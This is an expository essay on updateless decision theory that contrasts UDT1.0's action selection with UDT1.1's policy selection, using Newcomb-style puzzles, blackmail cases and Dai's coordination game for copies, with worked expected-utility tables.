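# Choosing an action or choosing a policy: when updateless agents need to coordinate with their copies in advance

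## What does an updateless agent choose, an action or a policy?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. Usually, the agent first revises its beliefs to fit what it has observed, dropping the possibilities that the observation rules out. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) under the revised beliefs. Updateless decision theory (UDT) skips the first step. Wei Dai (2009) proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion has taken place, and revised it in 2010.

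Both versions of updateless decision theory (UDT) rank options by how good they look before the agent observes anything. UDT1.0, from 2009, ranks single actions, while UDT1.1, from 2010, ranks policies, which are plans that cover every observation the agent might receive. Nate Soares, who has co-written several papers in this field, has claimed that the change matters only when several runs of the same decision algorithm must, in effect, coordinate before any of them has observed anything.

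### The basic terms

The counterfactual mugging puzzle illustrates most of the vocabulary. A very reliable predictor, called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has come up heads.

An *observation* is the input an agent receives before it acts. In counterfactual mugging, it is the news that the coin landed heads. An *action* is what the agent then does, which in this case is to pay or refuse. A *policy* gives one action (or a probability for each action) for every possible observation. For example, if an agent had to call out a number after seeing how a coin landed, "one on heads, two on tails" would be a policy. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before it observes anything. In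 counterfactual mugging, the prior gives each face of the coin a probability of one half.

*Prior expected utility*, written V, is the expected utility of a policy under that prior. In Dai's version of the puzzle, a program of a few lines, the agent starts with $100. If Omega never errs, an agent that pays ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, so V is $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way, so V is $100. An agent that updates on heads gives the tails branch a probability of zero, compares $0 with $100, and refuses. An *updateless* agent still gives the tails branch a probability of one half, so it pays. Paying has the higher V even if Omega sometimes errs, as long as its forecast is right with the same probability for payers and refusers and that probability exceeds 50.5%.

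Nothing the agent does on heads can cause a payment on tails. The payment depends on a *predictor*, a party such as Omega that forecasts the agent's action and acts on the forecast. A predictor can forecast an algorithm's output by running the algorithm, and that run is then a *copy* of the agent. A copy is any run of the same decision algorithm, whether in another person, on another day or inside a predictor.

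Copies are *logically correlated* because they are the same computation, so their outputs match without any causal contact. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares an agent and an accurate model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Dai's examples of looser correlation include a different program that always gives the same output as the agent's algorithm, and one that agrees with the algorithm on only some inputs.

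Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how such a link affects a choice. Two identical deterministic agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation, expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. But the two agents' actions cannot differ, so the only possible payoffs are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and cooperating is better. Cooperating is also better against an opponent who makes the same choice 90% of the time, with an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for defecting.

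### Why an agent might decline to update

Discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out is harmless in most situations, but it causes problems when other parties act on what the agent *would* do in situations it is not in. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code builds a virus that will crash the market. Once the virus is released, the agent will lose at least $150 million unless it wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher would also lose money in a crash, and so releases the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

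An agent that updates on the news that the virus is out will pay, because paying then costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand. Judged before any observation, then, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs nothing, even though refusing would be the worse action if the virus were already out.

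The same reasoning can favour carrying out a threat. The LessWrong wiki's article *Updateless Decision Theory* imagines that Alice has sworn to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. After a small theft, retaliating would only add to her losses. But if people like Bob rarely steal from people who retaliate, a policy of retaliating can leave Alice better off overall, since she seldom has to carry it out. This depends on how much the policy deters theft and how much retaliating would harm her. If Bob would steal regardless, the policy would have no benefit.

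Agents that update can show what the wiki article calls dynamic inconsistency. If they could commit early, they would sometimes commit to a different choice from the one they make in the moment. The two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both have this problem in counterfactual mugging. Causal decision theory ranks an action by its effects, while evidential decision theory ranks it by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action. An evidential agent that believes its choice correlates with Omega's forecast would promise to pay at any time before it learns how the coin fell. A causal agent would promise only if it got the chance before Omega examined it, because only then could the promise influence the forecast. Once they see heads, both refuse to pay. However, an agent that thinks it may be inside Omega's simulation can have reason to pay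 under either theory.

A defender of updating can reply that the coin *did* land heads, so paying is a certain loss with nothing in return. Higher average winnings across both faces will not persuade someone who denies that the average is the right measure once the face is known. That dispute is about whether to be updateless at all, so it does not help us choose between UDT1.0 and UDT1.1, since neither updates.

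According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, updateless theories can handle problems where the payoff depends on how the agent would behave under any observation. Related theories that do update are limited to problems where the payoff depends only on the agent's behaviour under the observation it actually received.

An updateless agent still acts on what it observes. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, from which the agent must forecast each draw and receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. The agent gets the best average score over all possible orders of drawing by stating, each time, the share of red among the balls still in the urn: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on. An agent that updates would make the same forecasts. The difference is that the updateless agent still counts every possibility when it ranks its options, including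 those inconsistent with its observations.

### The two procedures

Dai models the world as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm somewhere inside it, or as a list of such programs if the agent is unsure which world it inhabits. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives both versions a common notation, in which x is an observation, y is an action, E is one complete way for all the programs to run, and U(E) is the utility of E. M, which Dai calls the agent's mathematical intuition, assigns a probability to each E on the supposition that the agent's algorithm gives a certain output.

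UDT1.0 works as follows.

1. Receive the observation x.
2. For each available action y, find M(x, y, E), the probability that the world would run as E if the algorithm returned y on x.
3. Calculate the expected utility of that action: EU<sub>x</sub>(y) = Σ<sub>E</sub> M(x, y, E) · U(E).
4. Take the action with the highest total.

The x in these formulas marks which output the agent is choosing. The agent does not revise M after seeing x, so worlds in which it sees something else keep their weight. It can leave out of the comparison any of those worlds that do not depend on the choice, because they add the same amount to every action.

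UDT1.1 puts the observation aside until the end.

1. List every policy f that the algorithm might be carrying out.
2. For each policy, find M(f, E), the probability that the world would run as E if the algorithm carried out f.
3. Calculate its prior expected utility: V(f) = Σ<sub>E</sub> M(f, E) · U(E).
4. Keep the policy with the highest V and call it f\*.
5. Receive the observation x and take the action f\*(x).

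As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers f\* never has to calculate an expected utility again, because it can look up the answer for whatever it observes.

Both lists take M as given, so neither is a working program. Dai left open how an agent should form reasonable beliefs about mathematical facts it cannot prove, including facts about its own output. Dai also called the search through every option a simplification and the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a placeholder.

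Suppose there are two possible observations and two actions. UDT1.0 compares the two actions after receiving an observation, while UDT1.1 compares four policies, one for each way of assigning an action to each observation. With ten possible observations, UDT1.0 still compares two actions, but UDT1.1 compares 1,024 policies.

The LessWrong wiki article illustrates the four policies with an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and asks whether it would like $10 or $20. The questioner also simulates what the agent would have answered had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ.

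| Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

UDT1.1 compares the four rows and picks the last. When UDT1.0 sees heads, it compares only the answers "$10" and "$20", and the value of each depends on what M implies about the run that sees tails. If M implies that the tails run answers "$10" regardless of the answer on heads, then "$10" is worth $10 and "$20" is worth nothing. So UDT1.0 can choose the smaller sum, depending on its prior, as the wiki article notes.

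### Not updating and choosing a policy are different things

The agent that settles for $10 has not updated. Its mistake, if it is one, is that it chose its answer on heads while treating its answer on tails as something to predict. A UDT1.1 agent has no other answer to predict, because each policy already specifies both. UDT1.0 is therefore updateless but lacks *policy selection*, which is choosing the whole policy at once. *Not updating* determines which probabilities the agent uses to rank its options, whereas policy selection makes those options whole policies instead of single answers.

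Descriptions of UDT often blur the distinction between choosing an action and choosing a policy. The wiki article first defines the best agent as the one with the best policy according to its prior beliefs, and only later presents UDT1.0 as a version that chooses actions. Dai's 2009 post is similarly inconsistent. Its stated rule picks one output for the input received, but for the urn, Dai suggests that the agent could approximate the right forecasts by generating whole functions from histories to predictions and scoring each, which is a search over policies. The two approaches would be equivalent if the best actions for each observation always made up the best policy, but Dai published a counterexample in 2010.

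How the agent works out what would follow from an option is another question. Soares and Fallenstein treat policy selection and logical counterfactuals (suppositions about what would happen if an algorithm returned something other than its actual output) as two distinct insights. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, combines policies with a causal account of consequences. Barnett's agent also declines to condition on certain observations because, as the blackmail case shows, predictors and simulations respond to how the agent would act in a given situation.

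Functional decision theory (FDT) is a close relative of UDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Everything that depends on the function, such as a copy's action or a predictor's forecast, is assumed to vary with the output. Like UDT1.0, their main equation ranks single actions without conditioning on the observation, although they say in a footnote that they prefer to rank policies.

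To pay in counterfactual mugging, an agent only has to refuse to update on the coin flip. It has a choice only on heads, so choosing an action is equivalent to choosing a policy, and UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 both pay. In the $10-or-$20 question, the agent has to choose on both heads and tails, and UDT1.0 can fail. But having to respond to two observations may not be enough to cause this failure, and it remains to be seen which problems require an agent to choose its whole policy at once.

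## Why does transparent Newcomb's problem not need policy selection?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses between taking two boxes, A and B ("two-boxing"), and taking only box B ("one-boxing"). Box A holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected the agent to one-box, and has otherwise left it empty. In Robert Nozick's original 1969 version, box B is opaque. The agent observes nothing before it chooses, so its policy is just a single action.

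In transparent Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. A policy therefore has to specify what the agent does if box B is full and what it does if box B is empty, and the predictor needs a rule for which of these matters. In the standard version, the predictor fills box B if and only if it expects that the agent would one-box *on seeing box B full*, so what the agent would do on seeing it empty doesn't affect the predictor's decision.

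Transparent Newcomb's problem does not need policy selection because the predictor's rule refers to only one entry in the agent's policy, and UDT1.0 can work out the best choice for that entry on its own. The problem may look like a natural case for policy selection because the predictor does respond to the agent's policy: its prediction depends on what the agent *would* do if box B were full. Abram Demski makes this point in Rob Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. He says the problem is very confusing for anyone who does not distinguish actions from policies.

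### The four policies

Suppose first that the predictor never errs.

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | Empty box | $0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Empty box | $1,000 |

UDT1.1 compares all four rows and finds that the top two tie for first. When UDT1.0 sees a full box, it compares only two actions. If its algorithm returns "one-box" for a full box, the predictor fills box B and the agent gets $1,000,000. If its algorithm returns "two-box", the predictor leaves box B empty, and the agent gets either $1,000 or nothing, depending on what it does when it sees the empty box. Both amounts are far below $1,000,000, so UDT1.0 one-boxes whatever it believes it would do on seeing an empty box.

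In transparent Newcomb's problem, two-boxing on a full box is never the better choice, whatever the agent believes about the empty box. But in the $10-or-$20 question, a wrong belief about the answer on tails could lead the agent to give the wrong answer on heads.

UDT1.0 evaluates two-boxing by considering an empty box, even when it sees a full one. From seeing a full box, UDT1.0 learns only that it is choosing its output for that observation. If that output were to two-box, the predictor would have forecast this and left box B empty.

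An agent that updates on seeing the $1,000,000 drops every possibility in which box B is empty, so it compares $1,001,000 for two-boxing with $1,000,000 for one-boxing. Causal and evidential decision theory both then recommend two-boxing, though the evidential agent must give two-boxing some probability above zero to be able to evaluate it. The predictor foresees this, so neither kind of agent ever finds box B full, and an agent that takes both boxes leaves with $1,000.

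UDT1.0 must also choose an action for an empty box. If it is certain that it would one-box on a full box, both actions on an empty box are worth the same, because a perfect predictor would never show it an empty box. If it gives any probability to two-boxing on a full box, two-boxing on an empty box is better, because it might collect the $1,000. Either way, the two actions that UDT1.0 chooses separately make up one of the two best policies.

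### A predictor that is right 99% of the time

A fallible predictor breaks the tie. Suppose its forecast is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy. An agent that one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one finds a full box with probability 0.99 and an empty box with probability 0.01. Its prior expected utility is

V = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

An agent that always two-boxes usually finds an empty box, but the predictor mistakenly fills the box 1% of the time:

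V = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | V |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |

One-boxing on a full box is worth $979,990 more than two-boxing if the agent would one-box on an empty box, and $979,010 more if it would two-box on an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares do the same calculation with an unknown probability q that the agent two-boxes on an empty box. One-boxing on a full box is then worth $990,000 + $10q, and two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990q. One-boxing is worth more for every q from 0 to 1, so the agent does not need to know q.

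The choice for an empty box is just as easy, because two-boxing is better whatever the agent does with a full box. It adds $10 to V if the agent one-boxes on a full box, and $990 if it two-boxes. UDT1.0 therefore one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one. This is the best of the four policies, and UDT1.0 finds it without considering the two choices together.

The predictor does not have to be nearly this accurate. If it is right with the same probability for every policy, one-boxing on a full box has the higher V once that probability exceeds about 50.03%. The rule for filling the box matters more, since a predictor that also took account of the agent's action on an empty box could make policy selection necessary.

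### Counterfactual mugging

UDT1.0 pays in counterfactual mugging, where it has a choice on only one face of the coin and so has no second action to match. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which introduced the puzzle to LessWrong, calculates that an agent that pays gains $4,950 on average. The post also rules out contracts and reputation as reasons to pay. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it cannot sign a contract beforehand that would fine it for refusing. The offer is unique, so paying cannot earn the agent a reputation that would be useful later.

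In a symmetric variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays out $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other face. Paying on heads costs $100 if the coin lands heads and earns $10,000 if it lands tails, which adds $4,950 to V *whether or not the agent pays on tails*. Paying on tails likewise adds another $4,950. UDT1.0 can therefore consider each face separately and will pay on both, so it doesn't need policy selection even though each choice affects what happens on the other face.

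The variant also makes refusing harder to defend. In the original puzzle, when the coin lands the wrong way, an agent that refuses ends up $100 better off than one that pays. In the symmetric variant, an agent that pays on both faces gains $9,900 however the coin lands, while one that refuses on both gains nothing. A causal agent that updates on the coin will refuse, because its payment cannot affect what Omega has predicted about the other face.

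### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift into the city in exchange for $1,000, which the agent would have to withdraw on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000. The agent has now reached the city and must decide whether to pay.

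Suppose the driver is wrong 1% of the time about payers and refusers alike. For an agent that pays,

V = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.

For an agent that refuses,

V = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

UDT1.0 pays, because it compares these two figures even when it is safely in the city. Causal and evidential agents both update on having arrived, see only a choice between losing $1,000 and losing nothing, and refuse. The driver can usually predict this refusal, and so leaves them in the desert.

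Paying is better by $979,010. One-boxing on a full box beats two-boxing by the same amount, provided the agent takes both boxes when it sees that box B is empty. The amounts match because adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's figures gives $990,010 and $11,000, the values from the 99% version of transparent Newcomb's problem. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 in box A. An agent facing an empty box does have a choice, unlike a hitchhiker left in the desert, but it should simply take the $1,000.

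Yudkowsky and Soares use this equivalence to question the common intuition that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that people judge the two cases differently because of how they are presented. Readers vividly imagine dying in the desert in one story and the spare money in the other, and refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. A person could still have a moral reason to pay the driver, but that reason would be part of what the person values, and the calculation above counts only the stated losses.

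### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested its house, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of the following holds:

- the rumour is false, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter;
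- the rumour is true, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other, but not both". The agent has just received the letter, which explains all this. Suppose the prior probability of termites is 10%.

| On receiving the letter | No termites (90%) | Termites (10%) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter arrives, lose $1,000 | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | −$100,900 |
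| Refuse | No letter, lose nothing | Letter arrives, lose $1,000,000 | −$100,000 |

Paying changes when the letter arrives, but an agent that pays has the same 10% chance of termites as one that refuses. It also loses $1,000 whenever the house has no termites, so UDT1.0 refuses. If no letter comes, there is nobody to pay, so the agent again has a decision to make after only one of the two observations.

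An evidential agent that updates on the letter pays the $1,000. Given that the letter has arrived, paying would mean there are no termites and refusing would mean there are, so the agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. Anyone who can predict the agent can use this to collect $1,000 from it whenever its house is sound.

However, the evidential agent makes this mistake because it both updates on the letter and treats its payment as good news about the house. A causal agent also updates, but it refuses to pay because paying cannot remove termites. In the other puzzles, causal and evidential agents both lose by updating, so XOR blackmail is weaker evidence against updating in general, though an evidential agent would still do better in it by not updating.

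### What not updating achieves by itself

Soares drew a similar lesson in comments that Bensinger relayed to LessWrong. He said that he and others used to credit policy selection with many results that actually come from not updating. One of his examples was refusing blackmail. The agent refuses because of the effect this has in the world where nobody blackmails it, even though its observations rule that world out.

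In a case of this kind from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays. An agent that would pay always receives the demand and loses $1,000. Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, so the agent should refuse, even in the rare case where the demand has arrived. If the chance is above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and the agent should pay. UDT1.0 can work this out by comparing the two actions, as long as it still counts the worlds in which the demand never came.

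Counterfactual mugging also separates updatelessness from policy selection, because an agent that selects policies can still fail if it updates. In the exchange that Bensinger published, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for a case that distinguishes an updateless agent from one that updates but still evaluates policies, and Demski offered counterfactual mugging. An agent that updates on the coin can consider every policy, but it will find that the policies that pay leave it $100 worse off than the ones that refuse. It therefore refuses, while UDT1.0 pays.

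Soares also distinguishes the cases by asking whether all the instances of the agent need to coordinate beforehand, or whether each can "individually wing it" after seeing its own observation. In transparent Newcomb's problem, each can decide on its own. The instance that sees a full box should one-box and the instance that sees an empty box should two-box, and neither needs to know what the other will do.

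### Should the agent take the extra $1,000?

Many philosophers would say that UDT1.0 gets transparent Newcomb's problem wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique based on a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an agent who can see the $1,000,000 should take both boxes, since this guarantees $1,000 more. He likewise argues that someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay. Agents who would refuse may well receive fewer demands, but this person has already received one.

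Schwarz has a fallible predictor in mind, so an agent who takes both boxes can still see the $1,000,000, which would never happen with an infallible predictor. Out of 1,000 agents that always two-box, a predictor with 99% accuracy would show a full box to about 10, who would leave with $1,001,000 each, and the other 990 would get $1,000. Out of 1,000 agents that one-box only on a full box, about 990 would get $1,000,000 and 10 would get $1,000. The second group is much richer on average. But if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, each of the 990 who found a full box could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

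Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. He thinks we should instead compare how well agents do in the decision problems they actually face, regardless of how those problems came about. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the average is what matters. They point out that causal and evidential agents would commit to one-boxing if they knew about the problem in advance, and that an evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B. They find it strange for a theory of rational choice to recommend an action that its own followers would pay to avoid.

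A defender of Schwarz can answer that committing to an action in advance is often useful, but that this does not make the action rational when the time comes. Schwarz says that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. That seems right, because each test of success assumes one side's view of whether the agent should set aside possibilities it has ruled out. UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 both leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box, so if Schwarz is right that the agent should take the money, both are wrong for the same reason.

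## Where does choosing one action at a time fail?

When Dai proposed UDT1.0, he assumed that an agent choosing the best action for each observation would end up with the best policy. The theory already accounted for logical correlation between copies, and he expected this to coordinate their actions. In 2010, he described a game in which accounting for this correlation is not enough to coordinate them.

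Omega makes two copies of an agent and numbers them 1 and 2. It explains the game to both and tells each its own number. Each copy must then choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

Most people would soon think of a rule that wins, such as "number 1 takes A and number 2 takes B". When a reader solved the game by ordinary reasoning, Dai replied that his question was whether an algorithm could reach the same answer by considering logical correlation alone, as UDT1.0 has to.

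### Same answer or opposite answers?

Suppose the agent sees "1". UDT1.0 compares A with B, but the value of each depends on what the other copy does. The agent therefore has to work out what its algorithm would return on seeing "2" if it returned A on seeing "1". Both copies run the same algorithm, but on different observations, so their answers may match or differ, and Dai considers both cases.

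If choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B. Both options are then worth $0, so UDT1.0 gives no reason to prefer either, even though a winning rule exists.

If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses A. Both options are then worth $10, so UDT1.0 is indifferent and might as well take A, the first in the alphabet. But the copy that sees "2" reasons the same way and also takes A, so each copy gets nothing instead of the $10 it expected.

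The outcome is especially odd because either copy could have won $10 for both of them by switching to B while the other stayed with A. Neither sees this opportunity. Each believes that the other will choose the opposite action, whichever one it picks itself, so it expects to win $10 either way and doesn't realize that both are about to lose by choosing A.

Removing the tie between the two winning arrangements does not solve the problem. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a LessWrong post, led to a discussion of a variant in which both copies prefer one of the arrangements. For example, each gets $12 if copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, and $10 if they do the reverse. The discussion treats UDT1.0 as an agent that looks for proofs of the form "if every copy of me that sees this observation takes this action, I will get this much". A copy that sees "1" cannot easily prove anything of this kind about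 A, because the payoff also depends on a copy that sees "2". With the tie removed, it would choose correctly if it could assume that the two copies would take different actions, but the rules of the game don't establish this.

People disagree about whether UDT1.0 could win Dai's game if it had better beliefs about its copy. The question doesn't arise for UDT1.1, because UDT1.1 doesn't have to predict one copy's answer from the other's.

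### Choosing among the four policies

On seeing its number, a UDT1.1 agent puts it aside and compares every policy it could carry out.

| On seeing "1" | On seeing "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie for best, so UDT1.1 also needs a way to break ties. Suppose it takes whichever of the best policies comes first in its list. Both copies make the same list and apply the same rule, so both choose "A on 1, B on 2". Each then looks up the action for its own number, so copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B, and each gets $10.

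When two copies must take different actions to win, a shared tie-breaking rule makes them lose under UDT1.0, because they use it to choose between tied actions and so take the same one. Under UDT1.1 they win, because they use the rule to choose between tied policies, each of which already gives them different actions.

The copies have to break the tie in the same way. If each tossed its own coin to decide between the two winning policies, they would pick different policies half the time. Copy 1 might follow "A on 1, B on 2" while copy 2 followed "B on 1, A on 2", and both would then take A. Choosing this way would be worth only $5 on average.

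Dai presented UDT1.1 as a straightforward fix only for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. He also posed a harder game for two agents that are identical except in their preferences. If the first chooses C and the second chooses D, the first gets 4 and the second gets 5. If the first chooses D and the second chooses C, the first gets 5 and the second gets 4. If they choose the same letter, both get 0. Suppose each agent picks the policy that is best for itself and then plays its own part in it. Each plays D, expecting the other to play C, and both get 0. Dai could see no principled way for them to settle on one of the two good outcomes.

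*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* makes a similar distinction. If all the players in a game have the same utility function, a policy that is best for one is best for all, and no player can gain by being the only one to depart from it, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. This applies to Dai's numbered copies but not to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently.

### What if the copies toss coins?

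The copies might also choose at random. Let p be the probability that copy 1 takes A, and q the probability that copy 2 takes A. If their choices are independent, copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B with probability p(1 − q), and they do the reverse with probability (1 − p)q. Adding the two gives the chance that they differ, so the amount each copy can expect is

V = 10(p + q − 2pq).

The four policies in the table are the extreme cases, where p and q are each 0 or 1. For example, p = 1 and q = 0 gives $10, while p = 1 and q = 1 gives nothing.

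A coin does help a UDT1.0 agent that assumes its copy will act as it does. Taking A is worth $0 to this agent and so is taking B, but if both copies toss fair coins, they will differ half the time. Setting p and q to 1/2 gives

V = 10(1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2) = $5.

This is better than nothing, but neither copy can improve on it by changing alone. If copy 2 keeps tossing a fair coin, then q = 1/2 and V = 10(p + 1/2 − p), which is $5 for every value of p, so copy 1's choice makes no difference. Likewise, copy 2 can't change V if copy 1 keeps tossing its coin.

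To do better, they have to change together and in opposite directions.

| Copy 1's chance of A (p) | Copy 2's chance of A (q) | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $5.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | $5.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $4.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $5.20 |
| 1 | 0 | $10.00 |

A policy is *locally optimal* if it cannot be improved by changing the action (or its probability) at only one observation. It is *globally optimal* if no other policy has a higher prior expected utility. Flipping a fair coin at each of the two observations is locally optimal but has only half the expected utility of the best policy, so an agent that reconsiders one observation at a time can keep that policy indefinitely. UDT1.1 would not choose the coins, because it compares them directly with "A on 1, B on 2".

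### Two people, two days or one predictor

In Dai's game, two copies exist at the same time, but that isn't essential. A LessWrong reader replied to Soares's claim about when policy selection matters by describing three versions of the game, with red and blue rooms instead of numbers and a prize raised to $100.

- **Coordination:** Two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Each presses button A or button B. If they press different buttons, both get $100.
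- **Amnesia:** One person wakes up on two consecutive days, in a red room on one day and a blue room on the other, and on the second day remembers nothing of the first. Pressing different buttons on the two days earns $100.
- **Prediction:** One person wakes up once, in a red or a blue room, and presses a button. A predictor works out which button the person would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and pays $100 if the two buttons differ.

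If the two people in the coordination version run the same decision algorithm and the predictor never errs, all three versions have the same payoffs.

| Button in a red room | Button in a blue room | Coordination | Amnesia | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 each | $0 | $0 |
| B | B | $0 each | $0 | $0 |
| A | B | $100 each | $100 | $100 |
| B | A | $100 each | $100 | $100 |

UDT1.1 handles them all the same way. It finds the two winning policies, breaks the tie, and presses the button its policy gives for the colour it sees. UDT1.0 has the same difficulty in each. When it sees red, it has to decide what its choice implies about the button it would press if it saw blue, and the argument from symmetry applies just as it did to the numbers.

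The amnesia matters because someone who remembered the first day could press the other button on the second. Forgetting prevents this, just as walls prevent the two people from seeing each other's choices. In the prediction version, only one person presses a button, and the other copy is the predictor's calculation of what that person would have done. The chance of waking up in a red room doesn't affect any policy's value, because each policy has the same payoff whichever colour comes up.

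The $10-or-$20 question from *Updateless Decision Theory* is also a prediction problem, but it rewards matching answers. According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, UDT1.1 often gives the same result as UDT1.0 but ensures that an agent can "hunt stag with itself". In the stag hunt game, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to chase a hare should chase one too. An agent choosing its whole policy can commit both of its selves to the $20, which corresponds to the stag.

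### When both copies observe the same thing

Suppose Omega copies the agent but doesn't tell either copy its number. The copies see the same thing, so a policy has only one entry, and UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 are equivalent here.

Choosing one action at a time is enough for many games. The discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* includes one in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. Each gets $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. As long as Alice and Bob are copies with the same observation, a UDT1.0 agent can work out that if it presses button 2, both of them do, so each gets $200.

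Eight years before the numbered copies example, Dai (2002) described a less obvious case of this kind in *SSA and game theory*. Two copies of a person each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If both choose 1, the person wins a television and a stereo. If both choose 2, the person wins two televisions, one of them inferior, which is a worse prize. An agent that took the other copy's choice as fixed might still stick with option 2. If the other copy had chosen 2, switching to 1 would give the person either two good televisions or the inferior television and a stereo, with equal probability, and that gamble could be worse than not switching. Dai suggested that the copies could coordinate on option 1 ahead of time or implicitly. An agent using UDT1.0 doesn't need an agreement, because it knows that both copies will make the same choice and can compare the two prizes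 directly.

Numbered copies that can no longer see their numbers are less fortunate. Whatever probability p one of them gives to A, the other gives it too, so q = p and

V = 10(2p − 2p²) = 20p(1 − p).

This is highest, at $5, when p = 1/2. UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 would both toss a fair coin, and no decision theory could do better without a way to tell the copies apart. Policy selection is therefore useful only if the copies have different observations, since otherwise choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. Even with different observations, it doesn't always help, as the symmetric variant of counterfactual mugging showed.

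*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes the same limit using pennies. In one game, two exact copies each choose heads or tails, and each wins a point if their choices match. In another, each wins a point only if their choices differ. The copies can be sure of winning the first game, but in the second they can expect only half a point each. This seems strange because swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns one game into the other, and ordinary game theory treats such a change as irrelevant.

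However, the swap has to apply to only one player, and copies with the same observation can't tell which player they are. A commenter on the post points out that if they could see their numbers, player 1 could choose one option and player 2 the other. An agent that chose its whole policy would then win both games.

An observation that distinguishes the copies lets them act differently, but it also means that UDT1.0 can no longer rely on them to act alike. In Dai's game, hiding the numbers reduces the most each copy can expect from $10 to $5. In the $10-or-$20 question, however, hiding the coin would help UDT1.0, because it would then choose a single answer for both runs, and that answer would be "$20".

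Even the $5 depends on the copies tossing independent coins. If two exact copies in identical surroundings get the same results from their random number generators, they will always choose the same option and win nothing.

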